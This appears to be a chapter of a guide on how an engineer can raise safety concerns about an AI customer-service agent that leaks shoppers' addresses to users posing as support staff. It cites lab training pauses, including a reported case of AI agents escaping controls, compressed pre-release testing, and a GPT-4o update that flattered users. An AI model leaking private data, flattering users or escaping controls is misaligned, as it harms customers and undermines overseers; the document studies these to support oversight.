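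Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models again in late September, after another incident. OpenAI said it would resume only after testing the system further and confirming that it had closed the gap in its controls.

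Those pauses followed incidents that had made the danger hard to ignore, but Amodei said no incident had prompted Anthropic's next delay (Lotz, 2026). Lotz reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, that the company had put off the initial training of its next model until at least January. Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones.

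The companies gave up time that they considered valuable, so competition doesn't determine everything they do. A manager who tells Ruth that no company can afford to wait a month is exaggerating. But the pauses applied to training and testing advanced models, not to products already on sale, and the companies chose when each pause began and ended. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that works on AI standards, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions.

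### The calls for a joint slowdown

If every company slowed down together, none would fall behind. Amodei proposed in September that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. The four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

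Later that month, six AI companies and President Trump signed an accord covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that it was voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." At the end of November, OpenAI's leaders called for shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass people. By then Amodei was proposing legislation, though he still opposed a general pause.

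Voluntary schemes can work, but they seem to need someone who can punish cheating. Askell and colleagues compare the US nuclear industry's inspection body with a safety programme run by chemical companies. The nuclear body has the better reputation, perhaps because a government regulator monitors it and can impose sanctions. Similarly, when Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, Karpf objected that banks listen to supervisors because the government can penalise them.

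Antitrust law is also an obstacle, because it forbids competitors to make certain agreements that hurt customers, such as fixing prices or restricting supply. If frontier companies agreed to release their models later, customers would wait longer for better products, and the leading companies might keep their lead without earning it. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* itself credits competition with driving progress, giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power. Amodei conceded that some kinds of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support.

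The antitrust objection is strongest against agreements on release dates or the pace of research. Askell and colleagues argue that companies can cooperate on safety while competing on everything else. For example, a shared test for leaks that any company can use restricts competition much less than a promise not to launch agents before spring. If the law requires the test, the companies don't need a private agreement. Antitrust law also doesn't stop a company from delaying its own product, so it gives Ruth's managers no reason to refuse her a month to fix the order system.

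## How targets, pay and authority inside a company weaken testing

A company can release a bad product even though nobody there wants one. Suppose the sales director at Ruth's company has promised to connect 40 retailers by the end of November, and Ruth's manager expects a promotion if the agent launches on time. Both would rather the agent kept shoppers' addresses private. But their bosses will know within a day if either of them misses a target, and may never find out that the agent leaks addresses.

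### Rewarding what the company can measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) analyzes jobs with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. It shows that incentive pay, which earlier theory treated mainly as a way to make people work harder, also directs their attention, so a reward for one duty can draw effort away from another. One of its examples is a plan to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the tests and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

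In the simplest version of the model, both tasks are equally tiring per hour, and the employee willingly works up to some limit for a fixed wage. Say Ruth's limit is 40 hours a week. The value of her work is the hours she spends on new features multiplied by the hours she spends on robustness, so her work is worthless without both. On a fixed salary she doesn't mind how she divides the week. If her manager asks for an even split, she produces 20 × 20 = 400.

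Now the company adds a bonus for features. Every hour on robustness costs Ruth money, so she spends all her time on features. Even if she works 50 hours to earn a larger bonus, the result is worth 50 × 0 = 0. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that in such cases the best contract pays a fixed wage and no bonus, however well the company can measure the rewarded task.

Few engineers would drop robustness completely, because most take some pride in their work. In a more general version, each extra hour on features displaces d hours of robustness work. If the company can measure features exactly and robustness not at all, the best bonus for an extra hour on features is

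bonus = B₁ − B₂ × d,

where B₁ is what that hour is worth to the company and B₂ is the worth of an extra hour on robustness. Suppose B₁ is $100 and B₂ is $150. If d is 0.4, the best bonus is $40. If d is 0.7, the formula gives −$5, so the company should offer no bonus at all. But if work on features also made robustness work easier, d would be negative and the best bonus would exceed $100.

Holmström (2018), in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, described how some managers at Wells Fargo, under daily sales targets, opened accounts that customers didn't know about. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties. He also thought that pressure on BP's exploration arm to be more aggressive probably contributed to the Gulf of Mexico oil spill. A short delay in repairing a backup system seems to carry little risk, so people in a hurry accept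 it. Pre-release tests are easy to postpone for the same reason.

AI companies can track launch dates to the day and usage by the hour, but they may need hundreds of thousands of trials to estimate the rate of a rare failure reliably. Ruth can check whether her team's written targets favor what is easy to measure. If they cover retailers connected and conversations handled but not leaks, the company is rewarding only part of the team's job.

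Adding a target for leaks would help, but rewarding people heavily for a weak measure encourages them to test only the tricks the agent already resists. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest other remedies, including weaker rewards for the measured task, separate staff for the unmeasured task, and rules that limit what people may do. A rule is probably the easiest for Ruth to request. For example, the rule could be that a launch doesn't count towards anyone's target until the agent has passed the agreed tests.

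### Promotions and shares

Most employees receive a fixed salary, but hope of promotion can work like a bonus. Holmström noted that career incentives are sometimes strong enough to make bonuses unnecessary, and that they also favour whatever superiors can see. Launching an agent that 40 retailers use looks good in an application for promotion, but it is harder to get credit for delaying a launch to fix a leak, because nobody can point to the harm that the delay prevented.

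Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former members of responsible-AI teams at technology companies. The interviewees said product teams were generally friendly but short of time. One recalled teams telling her, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Product managers controlled the time and money a fairness test would need. They often consulted ethics staff only after the team had trained the model, when any change was likely to delay the release. Interviewees had more success when they joined at the design stage.

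Companies judged these teams by headline figures such as revenue or monthly users, and promotions depended on the same figures. An intern at a company that relied on user engagement said his job was to prove that leaving its product unrestricted would lose the company more money than restricting it. He never saw anyone find such concrete proof. An employee elsewhere had been advised to get the chief executive to include a measure of ethics or fairness among the headline figures.

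The study can't show how common these conflicts are. Most interviewees had jobs that put them at odds with launch schedules, and many people the researchers approached declined to take part, some because of non-disclosure agreements. One director who didn't work on ethics said he had never noticed such a problem near a launch. He said his company was well managed, although academics had repeatedly criticised it for racial bias in its algorithms.

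To see what her company rewards, Ruth can read its recent promotion announcements. If they praise launches and never mention how the products performed afterwards, she could suggest that the company wait six months before judging a launch. Holmström's theory supports this, because pay should depend on information that arrives late when that information is valuable. Frequent reorganisations make the delayed judgement harder, since the person who launched the product may have moved to another team by then. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees had three bosses during a three-month internship.

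Shares tie employees' pay partly to the company's reputation, but an employee who can sell soon after a launch gains from the excitement and avoids the loss if a scandal follows a year later. Holmström argued that short vesting periods, which let executives sell their shares quickly, encourage short-term thinking. A launch date just before a share sale is therefore a reason for extra care. Ruth can't change the share scheme, but she can ask for someone with little to gain from the date to approve the test results.

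### When the launch date comes first

If managers fix the launch date and development runs late, testing loses time because it comes last. A Washington Post investigation carried by the Sun Journal in July 2024 described this happening with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had launched that May. The launch was the company's first big chance to use a new procedure for testing catastrophic risks. Leaders had already set the date, and OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. Testers then squeezed the tests into one week despite employees' complaints. One insider said, "We basically failed at the process."

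A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, replied that a week had been enough for the tests. The team had rehearsed them and booked evaluators in several cities. It had also agreed with executives that if the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. A spokesperson said the company hadn't cut corners and would allow more time in future.

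Many of the employees who complained had expected GPT-4o to pass, so the episode doesn't show that OpenAI released a model it knew was dangerous. The fallback plan was also sensible, since OpenAI could respond to a bad result by changing the product without moving the date. But the plan could work only if someone had time to understand the results, and the team had warned the company's safety advisers that there would be little time to analyse them.

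In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing much further. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for the newer o3. OpenAI had promised to check whether extra training could make its models more useful for tasks such as developing biological weapons, but had reportedly done so only with older, less capable models. It also tested intermediate versions of models while still developing them. One tester called the shorter schedule "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

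OpenAI replied that automation had made testing more efficient and that the intermediate versions were nearly identical to the final ones. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The point about automation has some force, because a script can repeat overnight what once took people weeks. But automated tests mostly look for problems that someone has already thought of. The report, which Windows Central also covered, said that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

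An employee can often spot this problem when the launch date is firm and the test plan is still blank. She can ask which test result would postpone the release. If nobody can name one, the tests are probably a formality. A useful rule is to count the testing period from the day testers receive the final version. Then, if the developers finish a week late, the launch moves back a week and testers still get their ten working days.

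### The update that users liked

Two weeks after the report on testing times, OpenAI released a sycophantic GPT-4o update that it soon had to withdraw. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review.

The training had used a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so rewarding approval probably made the model more agreeable. Before release, the company had this evidence:

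| Check | What it found |
| --- | --- |
| Fixed sets of test questions | Generally good results |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the update |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some thought the behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| Release test for sycophancy | OpenAI had none |

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but release testing did not yet include this work. Managers chose to rely on good figures over a few testers' unease, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

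The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Those few days mattered because ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' judgement and the user trials look good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some models before release, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

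This is the company's own account, and it doesn't mention bonuses or a deadline, so it is better evidence about measurement than about pay. The testers hadn't identified sycophancy as the fault, so managers didn't dismiss a clear warning. But the new blocking rule is valuable because people often notice a problem before they can name or measure it.

Ruth may hear a similar argument if her manager responds to the leak by pointing to high satisfaction scores. She should ask whether those scores could have revealed the leak. A shopper who quickly finds her parcel will give the agent five stars, even if it gave her address to a stranger that morning.

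### How warnings become normal

A team can also grow used to a fault that keeps appearing without causing a disaster. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, after studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Rubber seals called O-rings were supposed to stop hot gas escaping from the shuttle's booster rockets. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers had added heat-resistant putty after trouble with the seals. The shuttle kept returning safely, and NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk.

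Before Challenger's last flight, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. The shuttle took off at 36°F and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people aboard.

Vaughan found that NASA had consistently followed its decision-making procedure, though she had expected to find managers who broke the rules to keep to a schedule. She wrote, in a passage quoted in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, that engineers and managers together came to see the situation in a way that let them carry on despite repeated evidence of a fault. AHRQ (2005), a US health agency's summary of her book, adds that knowledge was scattered among separate groups. A former OpenAI employee described a similar difficulty to the newsletter Obsolete in April 2025, saying, "I could never really tell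 what we had promised".

The shuttle's 24 flights without losing a crew were only weak evidence that it was safe. By the 3/n rule, that record is consistent with a loss rate of up to about 12% per flight, and none of those launches had taken place in such cold.

The same thing could happen at Ruth's company. In the first trial the agent leaks once, and someone adds a line to its instructions. It leaks again in the second trial, but no customer complains, so the team calls the leak a "known issue". By the third release, the team considers four leaks in thirty attempts normal. Phrases such as "it has always done that" are a warning sign, especially if nobody can explain why the fault is harmless.

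She could ask whether the team would accept the leak if it had first appeared that morning. It would also help to give every accepted fault an expiry date, so that someone has to justify it again before the next release. The people who want to launch should have to show that the product is safe enough. NASA instead expected Challenger's engineers to prove the danger, and they didn't have enough data.

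### Safety staff without a veto

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model supports giving launches and testing to different people, so that testers lose nothing by being thorough. But if testers can only advise, the launch team can ignore what they find. Few of the ethics workers Ali and colleagues interviewed could require a change before a release. Their study also cites a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody carried out.

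OpenAI merged its safety teams into research in July 2026, the second such merger in less than two years. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that the teams would now answer to a vice-president of research and safety, and that Heidecke, the head of safety, was leaving. Working closely with researchers may help safety staff influence a model early, which Ali and colleagues' interviewees found effective. But the merger also makes one executive responsible both for rapid progress and for the people who may need to slow it down.

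Accounts differ on whether OpenAI still has a preparedness team. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded it in July, as part of what Dent described as a restructuring (*OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, 2026). OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). In October, David Robinson, who had just left a safety job at the company, criticised its practice of releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when problems emerge. OpenAI calls this "iterative deployment" (Reuters, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, 2026).

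Safety staff have less influence if they fear for their jobs. That autumn OpenAI also dismissed several safety researchers over an alleged breach of trust. The researchers said the dismissals would make colleagues afraid to raise concerns, and OpenAI defended its decision, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that a former engineer at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in June, claiming that it had fired him for raising safety concerns. His claim concerns one dismissal, so it is weak evidence about how well xAI staffs its safety work.

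Outside evaluators don't depend on the company for promotion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised some of them "employee level" access, but the pilot programme appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Even with full access, evaluators could find problems but would need separate authority to stop a release.

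An unlimited veto would create the opposite problem. If managers blame testers for every failure but never credit them for a successful launch, testers have reason to keep blocking releases. A better rule would let testers stop a release only when it fails a criterion that everyone agreed on in advance. A senior executive could overrule them, but only by signing a written explanation that names the fault and accepts responsibility for it. Ruth can learn how much power her company's testers have by asking when they last delayed a launch and who made the final decision.

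## Raising the concern with managers and colleagues

Ruth has her transcripts and knows who decides the launch date. She can start by talking to her manager before she calls a hotline or looks into legal protection. It makes sense to begin with the mildest step that could work, because she can press harder later but can't easily take back a threat to resign. With two weeks left, though, she can give each step only a few days.

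### Bugs, features, products and purposes

An objection is harder to win when it calls more of the company's plans into question. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It’s about power*, collected 115 survey responses from software engineers about ethical concerns they had had at work, and interviewed 21 of the respondents. They sorted the concerns into four scopes:

| Scope | An engineer's concern | Response |
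| --- | --- | --- |
| Bug | A simulation of construction cranes seemed to be wrong | The company investigated and found a data-entry error |
| Feature | Rounding map coordinates would deny some people insurance | The client said she didn't care |
| Product | A model would find customers likely to take on unsustainable debt | No change to the code could have met the objection |
| The organisation's purpose | The company made payday loans | The engineer saw no point in raising it |

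The same engineer raised the crane and insurance concerns, so his courage and skill at persuasion can't fully explain the different results. A company usually wants its product to work as intended, so reporting a bug helps it do what it already planned. Somebody chose how a feature behaves, so objecting to it means telling that person they chose badly. Objecting to a whole product puts the revenue from it at risk.

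An employee who objects to the organisation's purpose is asking managers to close the business they run. The engineer at the payday lender imagined telling the founders, "either you shut down or I'm leaving", and hearing, "Alright, leave, I guess." The changes needed to meet a broader objection also require approval from more senior people. A team leader can have a bug fixed, but only the founders or the board can give up a line of business.

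Ruth can accurately describe the leak as a bug, since nobody meant the agent to reveal strangers' addresses. But if she also thinks that no language model should handle customers' records, she should say so. Otherwise the company may fix the leak and not understand why she is still unhappy.

### Proposing a fix

A proposed fix is most likely to be accepted when it takes little work and the person hearing it can approve it alone. One engineer told Widder and colleagues that his boss wanted an app to show where employees were at all times, although most had installed it on their own phones. The engineer suggested turning off the tracking whenever someone left the work site. His manager agreed that the company shouldn't monitor people's comings and goings, but rejected the change as "too much work".

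A manager can therefore agree with Ruth completely and still assign nobody to the repair. Ruth should ask who will do it and by when. Offering a smaller remedy that protects shoppers in the meantime also helps. The order-system team has now told her that the login restriction would take 20 working days. Cutting the agent off from the order system would take two. The agent could still explain the returns policy, and staff would handle anything about a particular order.

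An easy fix, such as rewriting the agent's instructions, can take the place of a better one. Ruth should say what each option would leave unsolved, and omit any option she wouldn't accept.

### Writing the memo

Rob Howard, who runs an AI education company, told IT Brew that developers can start by raising a concern with a manager in private. This gives the manager a chance to fix the problem without losing face. Ruth should then send a short memo the same day, because people forget conversations and remember them differently. Hers might look like this:

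| Part | What Ruth writes |
| --- | --- |
| Observed failure | The agent gives a customer's name, address and recent orders to a user who poses as a colleague in the support department. |
| Rate | It did so in 4 of 30 attempts with small changes of wording. The true rate could be anywhere from 4% to 31%. I attach the transcripts, with customers' details removed. |
| Who is harmed | Any shopper whose records the agent can reach. A stalker could use it to find someone's home. |
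| Remedy | Make the order system return only the logged-in customer's records. Until that works, keep the agent away from the order system. |
| Cost in days | 20 working days for the restriction, or 2 to disconnect the agent. |
| Decision requested | By Thursday, please choose between delaying the launch until the restriction works and launching on time without access to orders. |

Ruth sends the memo to one person who has the authority to choose. She gives the number of attempts because a reader who sees only "the agent leaks addresses" may assume it happened once by chance. She also gives the range, so that nobody can later accuse her of presenting 13% as exact. She leaves out her views on the company's culture because a busy manager would find them easier to argue about than the leak.

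A memo is most useful when the manager has been putting off a decision, because others can see later if the manager ignored a dated request. That record can also make a manager defensive, especially if Ruth copies in senior people before the manager has had time to reply. If the company decides to accept the risk, Ruth should ask for the reason in writing. She should keep the memo and transcripts on the company's systems, since taking copies home could break her confidentiality agreement.

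### Robbie Miller's warning at Uber

On 13 March 2018, Robbie Miller, a manager in the testing group of Uber's self-driving car unit, emailed the unit's head, its vice-president of software and five other executives and lawyers. According to The Information, which published the email that December, Miller warned that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage". He said the accidents were usually the fault of the technology or the backup drivers, who sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

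To support his warning, he wrote that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February" and that the cars shouldn't be hitting something every 15,000 miles, Gizmodo reported. One car had driven along a pavement for several metres, and he said colleagues had "essentially ignored" this until he spoke up. He would have expected managers at Waymo, Google's self-driving car company and his former employer, to ground the whole fleet.

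Miller also asked Uber to cut the number of cars on the road by up to 85%, stop testing after every accident and review incidents immediately, according to MyJoyOnline. Smart Cities Dive reported that he asked for better driver training and more than one operator in each car as well.

The recipients reportedly didn't reply, though Miller's superior told him the team would look into it. On 18 March, an Uber car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Police records showed that the backup driver had been streaming video on her phone.

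The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators, among other things, and traced these to an inadequate safety culture. Miller had warned about the operators five days before the crash.

Nobody can know whether a prompt answer would have saved Herzberg. Five days was too short to retrain every driver, but Uber could have parked most of the cars the next morning. If the danger was proportional to the number of cars on the road, cutting the fleet by 85% would have reduced the chance of a fatal crash that week by 85%. And a second operator in the car might have been watching the road.

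Miller's email was more specific than most warnings, but several things may have made it easier to put off. It combined measures that Uber could take overnight with a call for a culture "rooted in safety", which would take years. He sent it to seven people, and each could assume that another would answer. He was also about to leave for another job, so he had less to fear from his bosses but little chance to follow up. Ruth's memo deals with one fault, and she will still be at work on Thursday to ask for the answer.

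The warning did have some effect later. *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) reported that Uber had included its contents in an internal safety review after the death. The company told Corbett that it would resume self-driving tests on public roads only after making key safety improvements. It adopted many of Miller's recommendations when testing resumed months later, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018).

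Uber (2020) later published a list of changes that includes a camera that detects distracted operators and a two-hour limit on driving without a break or a change of position. The email became famous because someone died, so the case can't show how often such warnings fail.

### Linking the concern to what the company wants

Managers are more likely to listen when a safer choice also helps them meet a target. One researcher in Widder and colleagues' study worried that a facial identification system, which works out who is in a picture, would lead to bias and surveillance. He told his managers that the team had too few people to build it. They switched to an easier system that only checks whether two pictures show the same person.

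This kind of argument works only while the circumstances behind it last. If that company hires five more engineers, its managers may return to the original plan. Appeals to customer demand have a similar weakness because they depend on customers asking for the change. Another engineer who suggested making a virtual-reality product usable with one hand, as a famous competitor had done, was told that "nobody asked for it". Retailers likewise won't ask Ruth's company to fix a leak they don't know about.

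Ruth can best connect her concern to the sales director's promise to connect 40 retailers by the end of November. Launching without access to orders would meet that deadline, though the retailers would get less than they expected. She can also remind her manager that the company could lose customers over a leak.

But the company may make more money by launching on time with the leak. She therefore needs to say separately that the agent could help a stalker find someone's home, and that this would be wrong even if it never cost the company any money.

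### Finding colleagues who agree

Colleagues can help strengthen the evidence before they join in pressing managers to act. Suppose someone on another team repeats Ruth's test with his own wording and gets five leaks in thirty tries. Together they have nine leaks in sixty tries, which narrows the likely range for the leak rate from 4–31% to about 7–27%. More importantly, her manager can no longer attribute the result to one engineer's unusual wording.

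Colleagues with different jobs make the most useful allies. An engineer who works on the order system can confirm the cost of the repair, and someone in customer support can describe what happens when a shopper's details reach the wrong person. Andrew Duca, founder of a tax software company, told IT Brew that gathering colleagues who share the same doubts also helps an employee avoid looking like a "complainer".

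Support from like-minded coworkers can also ease the strain. One person Widder and colleagues interviewed used the staff directory to find such coworkers and started reading and discussion groups. Another engineer also started a discussion group and took concerns to executives, but left after seeing no progress. A group that meets every month without asking for a decision can become just a place to complain.

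Making a request as a group can also make managers more resistant to it. If six people arrive with a joint demand before anyone has spoken to the manager, the argument may shift to who organised them. Colleagues who already agree with Ruth may reinforce her mistakes. An open letter would escalate the dispute much further, because people outside the company may read it.

### Asking for different work

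An employee who can't change a product may still be able to stop working on it. Howard told IT Brew that many organisations will move people off a project they object to. One company in Widder and colleagues' study had a policy that nobody had to work on software for military use. Asking to move is easier at firms with many projects, and for senior staff. One respondent who used his seniority to move said that although he hadn't stopped the project, he hadn't contributed to it.

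Reassignment suits someone who objects to the product's purpose, such as an engineer who won't build weapons under any conditions. It is a poor solution for Ruth because the agent would leak just as often without her, and she would lose her access to the tests and her place in the launch meetings. Her replacement might not know about the leak. If she does move, she should first give her successor the transcripts and have them confirm in writing that the leak has not been fixed.

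### Refusing

Refusal works best when it is narrow and the company needs the person's cooperation. Ruth might say, "I'll keep working on the agent, but I won't sign the statement that it is ready for release." If the launch procedure requires her signature, her manager must fix the leak, change the procedure or find someone else to sign. Finding someone else is often easy, but that person must take responsibility for a known fault and may hesitate.

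An engineer who worked on hospital software told Widder and colleagues that he had refused to take part in a rushed update because he feared it would harm patients. He told his manager, "you are going to have to write me up or fire me". Management then reconsidered whether the update was necessary.

His objection had several advantages. It concerned one update, the harm was easy to picture, and the company could meet his demand by waiting. He had also resigned from a consulting project over a request to do something illegal, so he was probably willing to lose his job. This is his own account, however, and the study doesn't include his manager's.

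The engineer with the insurance concern fared worse when he refused. He suggested that the software give a third answer, "check further", for properties near a boundary. His manager reprimanded him for speaking out of turn in front of the client. After the manager threatened to fire him if he didn't do the work, he quit.

Some engineers refuse in secret. One told Widder and colleagues about deliberately building a poor tool for getting past spam filters, and another only pretended to finish a task. They felt powerless to object openly, and secrecy may have protected them for a while. But managers can't respond to an objection they never hear, and colleagues may rely on work that is broken on purpose. If an engineer's concern is that a product is unreliable, sabotage also makes that problem worse.

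### Threatening to resign

A threat to resign gives managers a reason to weigh the cost of losing staff against the cost of changing their plans. *People, Power and Technology*, a survey report by Miller and Coldicutt (2019) for the British think tank Doteveryone, cited an estimate that losing a technology worker costs a company about £30,000. If delaying a launch costs £200,000, one resignation at that rate would cost much less than the delay, but seven would cost more, at £210,000. Similarly, one of Widder and colleagues' interviewees said that leaders might give way if they expected to lose a large group of staff.

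The cost of losing a particular employee can differ greatly from the average. Losing Ruth a week before launch could cost far more than £30,000 if she is the only engineer who understands how the agent connects to the order system. But if three colleagues could take over her work tomorrow, the threat may achieve nothing.

If Ruth gives an ultimatum, she should demand something her manager can grant by a definite date. "Disconnect the agent from the order system before launch, or I will leave" is clear, but if she demanded that the company "take privacy seriously", the two sides would argue about whether it had complied. She should make the threat only if she means it, because people will discount her later warnings if she stays after a refusal. She must also expect her manager to accept her resignation immediately. Even a successful threat can damage trust, since colleagues may wonder when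 she will make another.

### Money, visas and workplace culture

An employee's personal circumstances can make the same step easy or reckless. Respondents told Widder and colleagues that savings, low debts and having no dependents made it easier to act. One said he no longer needed the pay because he had received life insurance money after his father's death. Others stayed quiet because they had medical conditions or families to support.

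Immigration rules can make speaking up even riskier. One interviewee said that Indian workers on H-1B visas, which let American employers hire skilled foreigners, often have very little time to find another job before they must leave the country. Losing a job could therefore also mean losing a home. Some people also feared bad references. A director told one engineer in the aid sector that their career there was "pretty much over".

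Speaking up was easier where staff trusted their bosses and could reach executives, and harder under hostile or very hierarchical managers. But being friendly with a boss could also make it harder, because some people didn't want to upset someone they liked. One man found it easier to raise his concern when he worked remotely and felt less attached to his manager.

The strain can be severe even for people who can afford to lose the job. One interviewee spent weeks in bed with depression after managers dismissed his concern. The engineer who raised the crane and insurance concerns said one assignment had distressed him so much that he vomited in the car park before work.

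A group can divide the risk according to what each member can bear. If Ruth has savings and a permanent right to live in the country, she can put her name on the memo and speak at the meeting, while a colleague on a work visa can check the figures.

### How often speaking up works

Surveys give a more hopeful picture than the interviews. In early 2019, Ipsos questioned 1,010 British technology workers for Doteveryone. Miller and Coldicutt reported that 28% of the workers, and 59% of those in AI, had seen a decision about a technology that they thought could harm people or society. Some of the examples resembled Ruth's, including poor security and products that companies had rushed out without proper testing.

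Only 10% of the people who had seen a potentially harmful decision did nothing. About half raised it with colleagues, nearly half went to a manager or the personnel department, and 29% told an outside body. Of those who reported a concern inside or outside the company, 79% said it was resolved satisfactorily, as did 93% of those in AI. Even so, 18% of the people who had seen such a decision left their company as a result, as did 27% of those in AI.

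The percentages for AI workers may be based on few people, but the published report doesn't give the size of that group. Only 53 respondents in the whole survey had left a job over a harmful decision. Since 16% of the AI workers had, there were at most about 340 of them, and probably far fewer. If there were 100, then 59 had seen such a decision and 16 had left. Even if all 59 had reported it, a 93% success rate would leave only about four dissatisfied.

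Olson and colleagues surveyed software workers in 2024 and early 2025 and asked how often giving an opinion to senior colleagues had influenced the final product. Of the 116 people who answered, 21% said rarely and 6% said never, while nearly three-quarters reported more frequent influence. But only 61% of respondents who saw ethical issues in their employer's software felt that the company valued their opinions on those issues. Of the 22 people who said their company put release deadlines first when developing new features, 14 said this interfered with the handling of ethical issues.

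The results look much bleaker in *A New Digital Divide?* (Miklian and Hoelscher, 2025), a survey from Oslo of 421 developers in and around Silicon Valley in mid-2024. Over half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. When asked about pressure to restrict people's freedoms, for example by building a feature that could be used for surveillance, 74% said they would build it and 26% said they would refuse or escalate the matter.

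| Study | People surveyed | What the main figure measures | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Miller and Coldicutt | 1,010 UK technology workers | Reported concerns resolved satisfactorily | 79% |
| Olson and colleagues | 217 software workers in many countries | People whose views rarely or never changed the product | 27% |
| Miklian and Hoelscher | 421 Bay Area developers | People who would build a feature that restricts freedoms | 74% |
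| Widder and colleagues | 115 engineers, mostly with long experience | Detailed accounts of concerns | No general rate |

These results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the researchers recruited participants differently. Ipsos' *Technology Professionals Survey* describes a ten-minute questionnaire for an online panel, with no quotas for particular jobs. The respondents included senior managers, who were more likely than junior staff to have seen a harmful decision and presumably had more power to reverse one. Widder and colleagues invited people with ethical concerns to come forward, partly through groups that discuss software ethics. People whose managers had quickly fixed a problem may not have thought it worth telling the researchers about.

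In a second round of recruitment, Olson and colleagues sought more women and people from poorer countries. Black and South Asian respondents were more likely than white respondents to say that their views had influenced the product. A different mix of respondents might therefore have produced a different rate.

All four studies also rely on self-reports. Respondents may call a concern resolved because the company fixed the product, or because a manager persuaded them to drop it. The Oslo question was hypothetical, and people may be braver or more timid in a real dispute than they expect. The Oslo results combine refusal with escalation, so the 74% may include developers who would object but then do the work.

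The kind of concern probably matters most. The British survey covered concerns from poor testing to addictive products, so it included faults that a company might gladly fix. Miklian and Hoelscher asked about something an employer had deliberately ordered, which is closer to a feature than a bug in Widder and colleagues' terms. None of the studies published success rates by scope of concern, so this explanation is a guess. Selling and Strimling (2026) note in *Shaping AI from within* that researchers still know little about AI developers' role in keeping their own industry responsible.

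The British figures also come from a time when 93% of technology employers had trouble hiring, which gave workers more bargaining power. Duca told IT Brew in 2026 that developers now worry about whether they could find another job if they lost theirs.

In Olson and colleagues' survey, people who often gave senior colleagues their views tended to say that those views changed the product. This may be because speaking up more brings more influence, or because people speak up more where managers already listen. To better judge her own chances, Ruth can look up the last five serious faults that colleagues reported before a launch and count how many the company fixed in time.

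## Formal reporting channels, contracts and legal protection

On Thursday, Ruth's manager replies that the agent will launch on time with full access to orders. Ruth has about a week left, and her next step is to use a formal channel, such as the compliance office or an ethics hotline. Before she files a report, she should find out who will read it, what her contract lets her disclose and whether any law protects her.

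The legal points below are general information, not legal advice. Ruth should talk to a lawyer before relying on them, because small differences in the facts or in where she works can change the answer.

### What a formal channel must do

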